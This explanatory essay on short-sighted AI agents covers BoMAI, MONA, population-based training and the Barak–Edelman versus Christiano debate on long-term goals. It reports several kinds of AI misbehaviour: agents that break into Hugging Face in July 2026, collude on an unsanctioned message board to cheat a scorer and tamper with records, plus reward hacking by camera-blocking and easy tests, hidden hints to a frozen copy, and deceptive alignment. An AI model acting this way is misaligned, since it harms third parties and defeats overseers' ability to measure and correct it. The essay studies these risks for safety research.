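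In the more serious incident, also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August and summarised in Greenblatt (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat in the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

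The investigators read the agents' written reasoning. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Other agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, or wanted access and computing resources that they could share. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. As far as anyone can tell, most of them wanted a good result in a test that would be over within days.

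If the agents' written reasons are accurate, a short-term goal was enough for serious harm, because they broke into a real company without needing to care about the following year. Their behavior also counts against premise 4 of the safety argument, that an agent which acts as if it had only short-term goals has little reason to gather power or to resist correction. These agents gathered access to other people's systems because it might help with a score due that week, and they tried to tamper with the records that would have shown their cheating. Control over the scorer is useful even for a goal with a deadline of a few days.

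However, some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others, and one agent passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do either. Perhaps these agents had come to care about the group's success, or perhaps they were continuing the pattern of teamwork in the messages they had read, much as agents in the drift experiments continue the patterns they see. The group was still trying to beat the test, so the agents' goal may have extended beyond their own scores but not much further into the future.

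Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why a model acts as it does, and the investigators looked almost entirely at material from one week in July. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into what causes such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. If training had rewarded agents for high scores regardless of how they got them, a short-term goal of this kind would be the expected result.

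The harm was serious but limited. None of the agents' stated reasons required keeping control of Hugging Face after the test, and a lasting seizure of power would probably require agents with longer-term goals. So the incident does not refute the claim that agents with short-term goals are less dangerous than agents with long-term ones. But it does show that developers can't rely on a goal being short-term to prevent harm while an agent is pursuing it.

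## Agents made short-sighted on purpose

An agent that is short-sighted only because its computer is slow may stop being short-sighted on a faster one. Developers can instead make an agent short-sighted on purpose by setting a limit in its objective, training or search.

### Three places to set the limit

A limited objective counts only the present step or the present episode, which is a stretch of activity with a definite end. The developers of the estate's manager could score its work every evening and have it maximise only that day's score, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Or they could have it maximise its total score for the week and ignore everything after Sunday night.

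Limited training changes how the agent learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, if the saplings survive the winter, training gives some of the credit to the autumn decisions that protected them, and the agent becomes more likely to make such decisions again. Developers can stop training from crediting earlier decisions for later results, so that each action becomes more or less likely only because of the score it earned at the time.

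Limited search is a cap on planning depth. The developers stop the manager from working out consequences more than, say, three days ahead.

Only the limited objective restricts what the agent cares about. With a capped search, the manager can still want oaks in year 100 and pursue them through value estimates. Limited training restricts which behaviour the developers reinforce. They hope this produces an agent with a short goal horizon, but the trained network may have some other goal. Most neural networks have no separate place to store a goal, so developers often use limited training to try to give the agent a limited objective.

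The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, describes a perfectly short-sighted agent as one that considers only how best to answer the current question. Proponents hope such an agent would have no reason to seek power or survival as a means to something else. A manager that cares only about tonight's score gains nothing from land it will control next year. It also gains nothing from behaving well this month so that the owner stops checking on it next month, because that kind of deception requires giving something up now for a later gain. An agent that never makes such sacrifices should show its bad behaviour during testing, when people can still correct it.

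The length of the episode matters too, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently wanted little more than a good result in a test that lasted days. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that an AI that cares only about the return on a single action might be less likely to take over than one that seeks reward across a whole episode. The two would usually behave alike, so the first would be just as useful.

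### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) designed BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), an agent with a limited objective. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it would eventually have no incentive to seek power over the outside world.

The agent's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent maximises only its total reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for each remaining step. The agent therefore receives all the reward it maximises before its text can affect anything outside the room.

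The room is essential because an agent that could act on the outside world during an episode might seize control of its own reward, even though it cared about nothing after the episode ended.

Suppose the owner of the estate goes into the room and asks how to have as many oaks as possible in 100 years. The agent proposes a plan, and the owner judges it, gives a reward, and then leaves to carry out the plan. The agent has a reason to make the plan convincing but no reason to care whether the oaks grow. Cohen and colleagues accept that the plan will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct plan. They suggest that operators could get better at judging by using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the plan.

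BoMAI starts with a huge set of hypotheses about how the world works and revises their probabilities as evidence comes in. At the start of each episode it takes the single most probable hypothesis and plans by it. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and this happens more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from it. The proofs need two main assumptions:

- The true description of the world, and of how the mentor acts, is among the agent's hypotheses. Given this, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the mentor has to step in less and less.
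- Take any highly accurate hypothesis on which the agent's actions could affect its current reward by way of the outside world. That hypothesis needs more memory than the true description does.

The second assumption deals with what the agent believes its reward is. The agent might believe it is the number the operator types, or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both beliefs fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent with the second belief might see a point in tricking the operator into starting something, once the operator has left the room, that leads to somebody altering the memory.

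To rule this out, BoMAI gives a lower initial probability to hypotheses that use more memory during an episode. A hypothesis in which the outside world stands still until the door opens needs less memory than one that tracks changes there. Cohen and colleagues prove that as this penalty increases, the probability that the agent eventually plans using only harmless hypotheses approaches 1.

That leaves open what the agent does before "eventually", and they offer only informal arguments about that period. Their evidence for the second assumption is also limited: among the better programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment. Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. It is useful as a proof that, if the assumptions hold, a highly capable agent need not seek power in the outside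 world.

Cohen and colleagues also draw the more general lesson that an agent may try to influence the outside world even if, in someone's diagram of causes and effects, it gains nothing by doing so. This is because the agent acts on its own beliefs about what causes what.

### Long-term incentives that survive a discount of zero

BoMAI's objective is part of its definition, but a trained agent can learn to give up reward now for reward later even when its designer sets the discount factor to 0. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward on each step.

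| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises an agent's reward by 0.5 on the present step and lowers it by 1 on the next, so an agent that cares only about the present step should always defect. A simple learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0 learned to do so. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many of the learners now cooperated, although each still had a discount factor of 0.

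A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it earns 0, while a steady defector earns −0.5. Cooperators therefore score higher when the procedure compares learners, and it copies them. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

Q-learning, another common algorithm, sometimes failed without any copying. It estimates the average reward for each action. If both situations in the table were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the learner repeats its last action most of the time, so cooperating mostly follows cooperation and earns 0, while defecting mostly follows defection and earns −0.5. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

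Something similar could happen on the estate if a company trained twenty managers on daily scores and, on the last day of each month, copied those with the highest scores that day. This would favour managers that had mended fences three weeks earlier. It would also favour managers that had spent the month persuading the owner to score generously, even if none of them cared about anything beyond the current day.

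Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that each inherits the results of another's choices. This mostly worked in the game, though the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and copying was very frequent. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommendations more accurate but also changed the readers' interests faster and further than ordinary training did.

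The game involves selection from outside the agent. *Open Problems with Myopia* lists reasons why an agent that really does care only about the present might act otherwise because of how it reasons. In its main example, pressing a button gives an agent 1 point in this episode and costs it 10 in the next. Its writers want agents that always press, because refraining means accepting a loss now for a later gain, as deception does. A short-sighted agent might still refrain, or otherwise disappoint them, for several reasons:

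- It may expect its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does. If all of them press, each ends up with −9, and if none do, each gets 0. So it may refrain for the sake of its own present score.
- It may not know where it is in time. Suppose the penalty of 10 falls on every agent after step 1,000. An agent that gives itself more than a 10% chance of being past that step expects to lose more by pressing than it gains.
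- It may suspect that an earlier agent is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, and defer to that agent's wishes to improve its chances.
- It may have a short-term goal that the developers didn't intend, such as never pressing the button.

Short-sighted training, the post adds, does not guarantee short-sighted thinking.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes an agent that assumes its actions have no effect on what other agents, or its own later self, will decide. Such an agent sees no point in misleading an overseer. But it would also see no point in asking a person to open a door. The protection also depends on the agent recognising which things are agents, because it could still manipulate a person whom it modelled as a collection of moving parts.

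The second and third reasons in the list have come up again in a more practical form. In February 2026, Redwood Research asked whether people or AIs far away in time or place could influence an AI that seeks reward. These distant people or AIs might promise to reward its present actions much later, or run many copies of it in simulations with different rewards. Developers control the rewards in their own training fairly tightly, but they can't stop others from making competing offers. A later commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* thought that, given suitable training environments, the standard training methods of 2026 mostly discourage deals between an agent and its copies. The commenter was still concerned about agents that suspect they are in a simulation.

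Short-sightedness can also make an agent easier to corrupt. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) warns that other AIs or people trying to take power could easily win over many such agents, because it takes little to satisfy them. A manager that cares only about today's pay would take down the deer fence for a neighbour who offered slightly more than the owner, while one that wanted oaks in year 100 would refuse. The post adds that an ambitious goal might need to arise only once, perhaps by chance or because somebody gave an AI an unusually ambitious task, and could then spread between AIs through shared memory.

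### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A manager that learned only from each day's immediate results might never plant an oak, because planting takes work today and shows no benefit for years. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way round this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Filan (2025), who interviewed one of them, David Lindner, summarises the method as optimising actions against a person's sense of whether they are generally good. On the estate it would work like this:

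1. The manager chooses an action, such as planting the north slope.
2. An overseer, here the owner, scores the action straight away. The score is the immediate reward plus an approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for later.
3. Training makes the action more or less likely according to that score alone. Nothing that happens later passes any credit back to it.
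4. The manager chooses its next action, and the overseer scores that one separately.

Ordinary training optimizes a policy for the total of immediate and discounted later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with approval for the present action, so it optimizes the policy for immediate reward plus approval in each situation.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps of the hack are useless without each other. Suppose the owner counts saplings every Friday through a camera. On Monday the manager turns the camera towards a crowded seedbed, and on Friday it gets an excellent score. Ordinary training passes credit for Friday's score back to Monday's action, so the manager learns the trick. With MONA, the reward for turning the camera depends only on what the owner thinks of that action on Monday. As long as turning the camera doesn't look like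 a good idea to the owner, the manager has no reason to learn to do it, even if the owner doesn't realise that it is the first half of a trick.

An agent has a control incentive over something if it could better achieve its objective by controlling that thing directly. Farquhar and colleagues state in Theorem 3.1 that when a MONA agent takes an action, it has a control incentive over the current state, the current reward and the current approval, but not over any later state or reward. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over all of them.

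The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An earlier result shows that an agent has a control incentive over something exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to something the agent is maximising. In ordinary training, the action affects the current state, which affects later states and their rewards, and the agent's objective counts all of those rewards. In MONA, the objective counts only the current reward and approval. No arrows lead from later states to either of these, so the agent has no incentive to control later states.

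The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumptions. The overseer must give the approval without seeing the action's later results; otherwise, the diagram would have arrows from later states to the approval. The theorem also describes the objective that training maximises, which may differ from the one the trained network pursues. The warning about diagrams from Cohen and colleagues applies here too. Even without these problems, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making today's work look more useful than it is.

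### Simple tests and a blocked camera

The researchers tested the method on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model solved small Python problems in two steps. First, it wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the output that a correct program should produce. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Then the model wrote a program and received a reward based on how many of its own tests the program passed.

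The model could cheat by writing tests that were correct but too easy. For example, if the problem was to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, it could write ten tests where the right answer is always yes. A program that always answers yes would pass them all.

Both kinds of training used the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the test-writing step for the program's success, and MONA didn't. The researchers ran each kind ten times with different random seeds and checked the programs against good tests that the model never saw. Ordinary training produced easy tests, high rewards and programs that did badly on the hidden tests, while MONA produced lower rewards and better programs.

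This is good evidence that cutting the link between steps can remove a hack that nobody has detected. But the task had only two steps, so the future was only one step away. To leave room for improvement, the researchers also told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, and they think this subtly affected what it learned. In another two-step test, on loan applications, ordinary training again led to multi-step reward hacking and MONA did not.

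The experiment with longer sequences used a gridworld, a simple simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent earns 1 point each time it pushes a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points on every step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera's view with a box.

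The agent planned by dynamic programming over a chosen number of steps, which the researchers call its optimisation horizon. The approval came from the values of a policy that does the task as intended. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon at which it did well without cheating.

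In this gridworld, the agent learns by planning, so limiting its training is the same as limiting its search. With a horizon of five steps, it plans five steps ahead and relies on the overseer's estimate for everything after that.

In another test, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to lead them to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding information in their opening bids, but ended up bidding honestly under both ordinary training and MONA, so the test couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

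### People supply the value estimate

An agent that knows the exact value of each possible next situation needs to look only one step ahead to act as well as possible. Approval can stand in for those values. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of the next situation under the best policy, a MONA agent will follow the best policy. If it equals the value under some expert's policy, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. Both results follow from the Bellman equation. Farquhar and colleagues also note that MONA is formally similar to the method of Cheng and colleagues, which replaces part of an agent's horizon with a guess at later value. Cheng and colleagues wanted faster learning rather than safety.

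The reply to the safety argument was that an agent can pursue a far-off goal with little planning by using short-term proxies. MONA uses one such proxy, the owner's approval, for safety. The owner wants as many oaks as possible in 100 years and scores each day's work by that goal. If training succeeds, the manager wants only today's score. Its goal horizon is then one day, but its work still serves the 100-year goal as well as the owner can judge.

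But if this manager learns of a disease that kills the trees when they are forty years old, it has no reason of its own to change what it plants, so it will keep planting the same trees until the owner's scores change. This makes it less useful when it knows more than the owner. It also means the owner can redirect it, because it has no century-long plan of its own to defend.

The proxy also includes the owner's mistakes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, starts from the premise that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. MONA mixes the two deliberately, since the owner approves of mending the fence in the belief that fences lead to oaks. If that belief is false, the manager will mend fences perfectly and the estate will have fewer oaks than it could.

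### What MONA leaves open

Basing approval on results can bring back reward hacking, even though results are more reliable than forecasts. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of an agent finish the task after each action and used the outcome as the approval for that action. The agent being trained could no longer cooperate with its own later self, but it learned to hack the reward by passing hidden hints to the frozen copy.

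Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to set approval. At the safest end, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves, and approve an action only if it would help them do so. This rules out any plan that the overseers couldn't complete. Overseers could instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, a less restrictive option that the researchers expect to be right in many cases. They could also hand the prediction to a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But traders who noticed a trick might correctly bet that it would earn a high reward, without mentioning that it was a trick. At the far end, overseers wait for the actual outcome and pass all the credit back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect safety to fall and measured reward to rise along this range, but they left testing this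 to later work.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. A chatbot can also flatter its user in one step. The researchers consider such hacks easier to detect, provided that developers make each step small enough to judge accurately and too small to do unacceptable damage. Even an afternoon's work can do lasting damage, such as felling a 200-year-old oak on the estate. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable agent.

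Removing an incentive also does not rule out the behaviour. A model may bring habits and aims from earlier training into the short-sighted stage, and developers who give it a "character" may give it reasons to cheat that are unrelated to its rewards. Farquhar and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who in 2020 questioned the value of short-sighted training because a network may learn to pursue its own goals while it runs.

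Even a perfectly optimised agent with a short horizon can carry out a long trick by accident, if the first steps happen to score well for other reasons and bring it close enough to finish. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. In the researchers' example, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads somewhere worse on the third. The researchers think an agent is much less likely to find a harmful trick by luck than by planning. This is a reasonable judgement, but they don't claim to have proved it.

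The method also loses good strategies that nobody understands. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. If human experts had scored each of its moves in training, the program would probably never have learned to play it. A manager that discovered an odd but excellent way of growing oaks would have the same difficulty unless it could explain the idea to the owner. The manager could still do better than the owner, because people can often recognise a good plan they could not have thought of.

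### Google DeepMind's assessment, and a small test since

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, so the loss of performance wasn't worth it. They expected this to change as agents learn strategies that people can't follow, and thought MONA might then be necessary, though not sufficient. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor. They argue that training an agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behavior that survives is whatever the monitor can't detect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also from Google DeepMind, likewise describes a tradeoff between safety and performance in limiting an agent's planning horizon,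 and discusses MONA in that context.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 weakens the case for waiting, because the agents did real damage before anyone stopped them. It is unclear whether training like MONA would have prevented the break-in, because nobody has established which training produced the behaviour.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the gridworld and to the question of how to set approval. Using data that Google DeepMind had released, he confirmed the original contrast for neural-network agents. Under ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases.

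Those figures depend on perfect approval, calculated from a policy already known to be good. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. One simple statistical model predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

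As Heath points out, this doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that mostly fails at its task has few chances to cheat at it. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he ran most settings only once. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task properly or to block the camera.

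## Whether short-horizon systems would be enough, and would stay short-horizon

Deliberately making agents short-sighted is worthwhile only if they are useful enough for people to choose them and don't acquire long-term goals anyway. In November 2022, Barak and Edelman argued that most of AI's power would come from systems with short-term goals, and that training would not normally give those systems long-term ones. Paul Christiano replied in the comments on their essay that Barak and Edelman had overlooked two ways systems could acquire long-term goals. Neither requires skill at long-term planning.

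### An AI chief executive and an AI adviser

Barak and Edelman assume that some future AI will do far better than today's humans across many fields. They argue that humanity could lose control of such AI only if two hypotheses are both true:

1. There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

Hypothesis 2 is included because an AI trying to take over would face people who also have AI, and who could use short-term systems to secure their computers, write software and do research. The AI would have to be stronger than people with that help, which is much harder than being stronger than people are now. Most of the essay argues against this hypothesis.

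Barak and Edelman say that an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of what it has done is that it was trying to reach that goal. They call a goal long-term if reaching it takes planning on the scale of a world takeover, over long periods and among many other agents. Winning a game of chess and picking stocks today for the best return next week are short-term goals, while maximising a company's value over a decade is a long-term one. This definition ties the goal horizon to the planning that the goal requires, so it doesn't clearly cover the estate manager who wants oaks in year 100 but plans only three days ahead. Christiano's reply is about agents much like that manager.

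Barak and Edelman compare the two kinds of system by imagining two firms. In one, a human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the executive can follow the reasoning and check later whether market share went up. In the other firm, an AI is the chief executive. It follows a strategy that makes no measurable progress along the way and that nobody can explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The firm would have to trust the AI blindly until the strategy succeeded. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do this. They also doubt that the firm would gain much from it, because they think the real world is too chaotic for such strategies.

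One commenter objected that a human executive can read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, while an AI could take in tens of millions of times as much. If the executive turns the advisers' reports into a strategy, the executive's reading speed limits the firm. If the advisers' analysis in effect settles the strategy, the firm has built a long-term planner out of short-term parts, and the executive is superfluous. Barak argued that people choose leaders largely for whether they trust them, so an AI would have to be far better than a human to get the job. That could keep a human in the post, but an executive who signs whatever the advisers recommend provides little protection. The case for AI advisers is strongest where people can check each piece of advice by its results.

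### Taking short-term parts out of a long-term system

Even if the most powerful AIs have long-term goals, Barak and Edelman think people may be able to extract parts of them that are just as powerful but have only short-term goals. They point out that parts of AlphaZero inspired improvements to Stockfish, a chess engine that then beat programs trained the way AlphaZero was. They also argue that a complex system could explain its findings to a simple checker, because checking is easier than discovering. For example, quantum mechanics took several scientific revolutions to discover, but undergraduates now learn it.

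Christiano answered that extracting short-term modules has so far seemed extremely difficult, that it isn't clear how to do it even in principle, and that Stockfish didn't look to him like a successful example. By Barak and Edelman's definition, winning at chess is a short-term goal, so AlphaZero was never a long-term system. Edelman agreed that extraction would more likely than not be extremely hard. Barak called it an open question, but he thought people might face the opposite problem of keeping systems that start with short-term goals from accidentally developing a long-term one.

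### Why GPT-3 doesn't say "blah"

Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, partly because distant rewards give a weak learning signal. Their standard example is a language model learning to predict the next token. They expect the model to learn little more on the job. By their estimate, a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. The worker would need 500,000 years to take in that many (the essay gives 5 million).

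They then argue that a long-term goal will reliably emerge from short-term training only if it has a causal link to the training objective, or at least a lasting correlation with it. Suppose a language model had the goal of getting the best total score over a long text it was writing itself. It could write "blah" repeatedly. The first few would score badly because they are hard to predict, but after ten or so, the next "blah" would be easy to predict and would score well.

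Suppose an ordinary word adds 3 penalty points to the model's total on average, each of the first ten "blahs" adds 10, and each later "blah" adds almost none. From the 34th word on, a model that writes only "blah" has the lower total. But GPT-3, the language model of the time, doesn't do this. It was trained to predict text that people had already written, so its predictions couldn't make later words easier to predict, and training never rewarded it for accepting a higher penalty now to get a lower one later.

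The same reasoning applies to an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score for it, and pass easily from then on. Barak and Edelman say this worry is unfounded if developers train the system on each task separately. That condition matters, because in Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, passing credit between the two steps was enough to produce tests that were too easy. So the "blah" example is good evidence about training that scores each output on its own, but little evidence about training that passes credit from later steps to earlier ones.

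Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that training in short episodes could still produce long-term goals by accident, for subtle reasons. They think avoiding this would be easier than giving the right long-term goals to an AI that is meant to have them.

### What Christiano concedes

Christiano agreed with much of the essay. He thought AI would probably have its greatest advantage over people in short-term, well-defined decisions, and that it could be productive to focus on systems with limited short-term goals and to rely on checking work being easier than producing it. He said this, together with a deliberate effort to keep systems narrow, could significantly delay when alignment failures become fatal, though not indefinitely. He was also sceptical of stories in which an AI rapidly improves itself without limit or outwits humanity with brilliant long-range schemes. He put the chance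 of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%, depending on what counts as one, and considered that high enough to make it a leading threat to humanity's survival.

Christiano disagreed mainly about hypothesis 2. He said that Barak and Edelman had considered only one reason why powerful systems might have long-term goals, namely that people train them to have such goals in order to use their long-range planning. He described two other reasons, and thought that only one of the essay's six claims, the one about extracting short-term parts, was relevant to either.

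### Penalties for what people find out later

Suppose a business trains an AI to write software. The business can judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its choices, or by running it and seeing what users say in the first hour. Running the code is usually a much better test, so competition may push businesses towards it. But training on those results also favours an AI that fakes user reports, alters logs or hides signs of trouble, and these take only short-term skill.

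If the business discovers such tampering weeks later, it may add those cases to the training data as examples of what not to do. The AI could then learn not to tamper, or it could learn only to avoid tampering that people would eventually discover. In the second case, it cares about what happens long after its task has ended, even though the business wanted a programmer with only short-term goals. Christiano compares this to overfitting.

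People can end up selecting for long-term goals even if nobody trains on the bad examples. Say that 95 of 100 AI systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever it benefits them immediately, while 5 have long-term goals and hold back because they expect somebody to find out. If people discard every system they catch, the 5 remain. Whether people train on the bad examples or discard the systems they catch, they lengthen the horizon by judging the AI on events long after the task, so Barak and Edelman's assumption that training stays short-term no longer holds. MONA is meant to avoid this by never passing credit or blame back from later events.

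Christiano wrote in 2022 that he would "wildly guess" a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem soon enough to matter if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. His estimate does not cover whether people would then respond by creating systems with long-term goals. He thought the problem would be welcome in some ways, since researchers would have something concrete to work on.

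Edelman replied that for society to miss the problem, people would have to ignore the concern Christiano was raising, and the AIs would have to cover up their tampering almost without fail, which is very hard even for a superhuman system. He also suggested that a company that employs a dishonest AI mostly harms itself, much as it does with a dishonest employee or shoddy accounts, so it has reason to act. Another commenter thought most of the harm would fall on society, as with climate change. In this scenario, each business trains its AI until it no longer sees accounting fraud, and has no reason to find out whether the AI has become honest or is just careful not to get caught.

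Christiano accepted that tampering would hurt profits. He thought companies would train it away quickly for that reason, and that without a fairly easy technical solution they would face strong pressure to do so in a way that overfits. A financial loss only gives a company a reason to stop tampering that it can detect.

### Almost any long-term goal will do

Christiano's other mechanism is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training because it wants to keep a goal that its developers didn't intend. Suppose developers train several estate managers and score them by how many saplings are alive after 30 days. One manager wants only a high score. Another wants as many beeches as possible in year 100, and a third wants a deer park. The manager that wants beeches realises that training will change it if it scores badly, and that it may then stop wanting beeches. So it looks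 after the saplings as well as it can, and the manager that wants a deer park does the same.

All three get the same score, so training on that score does not favor the first. Christiano points out that a very wide range of long-term goals lead to good performance, while very few short-term goals do, essentially just the goal of scoring well. His point also answers Barak and Edelman's demand for a link between the long-term goal and the training objective. Beeches have nothing to do with the 30-day score, but a system that wants almost anything in the distant future has a reason to score well now.

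This is the strongest form of the reply to the safety argument. The manager needs to be good at a short-term task, have one preference about the far future, and conclude that it should score well for now. It can reach the same conclusion every day without any plan for the century. A high score is its short-term proxy for that long-term preference, and the developers measure the score after every run. Christiano says the mechanism works even if the system is worse than a human at long-range reasoning, so chaos and the computation that deep search requires don't protect against it.

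In 2022 he guessed a 25% chance that this would become a serious issue soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes. He called the mechanism speculative but plausible, and expected to learn much more about it over the following 5 to 10 years.

Edelman also found it plausible, but gave three reasons for doubt:

- If the part of a system that holds its goal is separate from the rest, developers might be able to penalise long-term goals directly. If it isn't separate, describing the system as pursuing a single goal may be misleading. Christiano asked what such a penalty would look like.
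- A system with a long-term goal has to work out within each run that it should do well, and how. A system with the right short-term goal can learn how to do well over many runs. Edelman expected the second to score better, and training would then favour it.
- For hypothesis 2 to be true, deceptive alignment would have to happen practically every time. If it happened only often, people could still use the systems without it.

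Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much less dangerous than consistent deception, and more likely, particularly if people tried to prevent it. But people might not be able to tell which systems were deceptive. And if systems that only wanted reward kept tampering with their measurements, people would discard them and keep the deceptive ones, which would behave better.

The argument depends most on the premise that training produces a lasting long-term preference. The mechanism explains why training might not remove such a preference, but it doesn't show that one will arise. Counting the goals that would lead to good behaviour doesn't settle the question because, as Thorstad argued about power, the number of possible goals is a poor guide to which ones a real system has. Christiano himself called it a messy empirical question.

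The premise would be less plausible if researchers deliberately gave models a long-term goal and ordinary short-term training usually removed it. It would also be less plausible if news about the distant future, like the reservoir in year 80, made no difference to what trained models do, even when they have no reason to hide their preferences. Good behaviour in training would not count against the premise, because deceptive systems would behave well too.

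Even a deceptive system would have to succeed against people with AI help. When a commenter suggested that such a system could slowly gather resources, Edelman asked why it would be more likely to take over than an ambitious human with short-term AI. Christiano's worry about defence suggests one answer, which is that the systems people rely on for protection may join the takeover if the most effective AIs all have long-term goals and can get what they want by working together. Barak and Edelman's case against hypothesis 2 therefore depends on the AIs that help people really having short-term goals.

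### Short-horizon systems and safety research

If people can keep some systems short-sighted, they could use them to make later AI safer. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training, Carlsmith argues that much of this work doesn't need long-term goals. Short-sighted systems could write research papers under fairly short-term supervision, run brief experiments, look for bugs in code and test security. He expects the period when this research matters most to be worryingly short anyway.

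Some people object that safety will require a task too long and difficult for humans, such as a single large act that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. They conclude that only a superhuman AI with long-term goals could do it. Carlsmith thinks this conclusion is too strong. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but don't know how. You ask an AI for a plan, and then for the next step as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward you give it for each suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If you can recognise a good next step, the AI's best way to get rewarded may be to suggest steps that really lead to the money.

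The AI may think about the whole year, but its final goal extends only to the next reward you give it. Carlsmith notes that if it fools you, you get plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans designed to help it take over.

Evan Hubinger and Yudkowsky had a similar argument in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub 2021). Yudkowsky used the example of designing a tiny machine that has to work over hours and days. He held that if an AI's plans succeed in producing particular far-reaching effects, something in the system must have reasoned about those effects, however short-sighted its parts are. Hubinger agreed, but said an AI can reason about distant consequences without caring about them. It might care only about giving the answer that some trusted process would give. Such an AI is the reverse of the estate manager, because it plans far ahead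 but its goal extends only to its next answer.

A commenter objected that if the trusted process would deceive people, a good imitation would too, while a poor imitation might lose the ability that made the process useful. Hubinger replied that developers should imitate only processes that wouldn't deceive anyone. He admitted that his main example, an idealised arrangement of people consulting copies of themselves, was probably not capable enough, and proposed more powerful objectives instead. So developers would still have to find an objective that is both safe and powerful enough.

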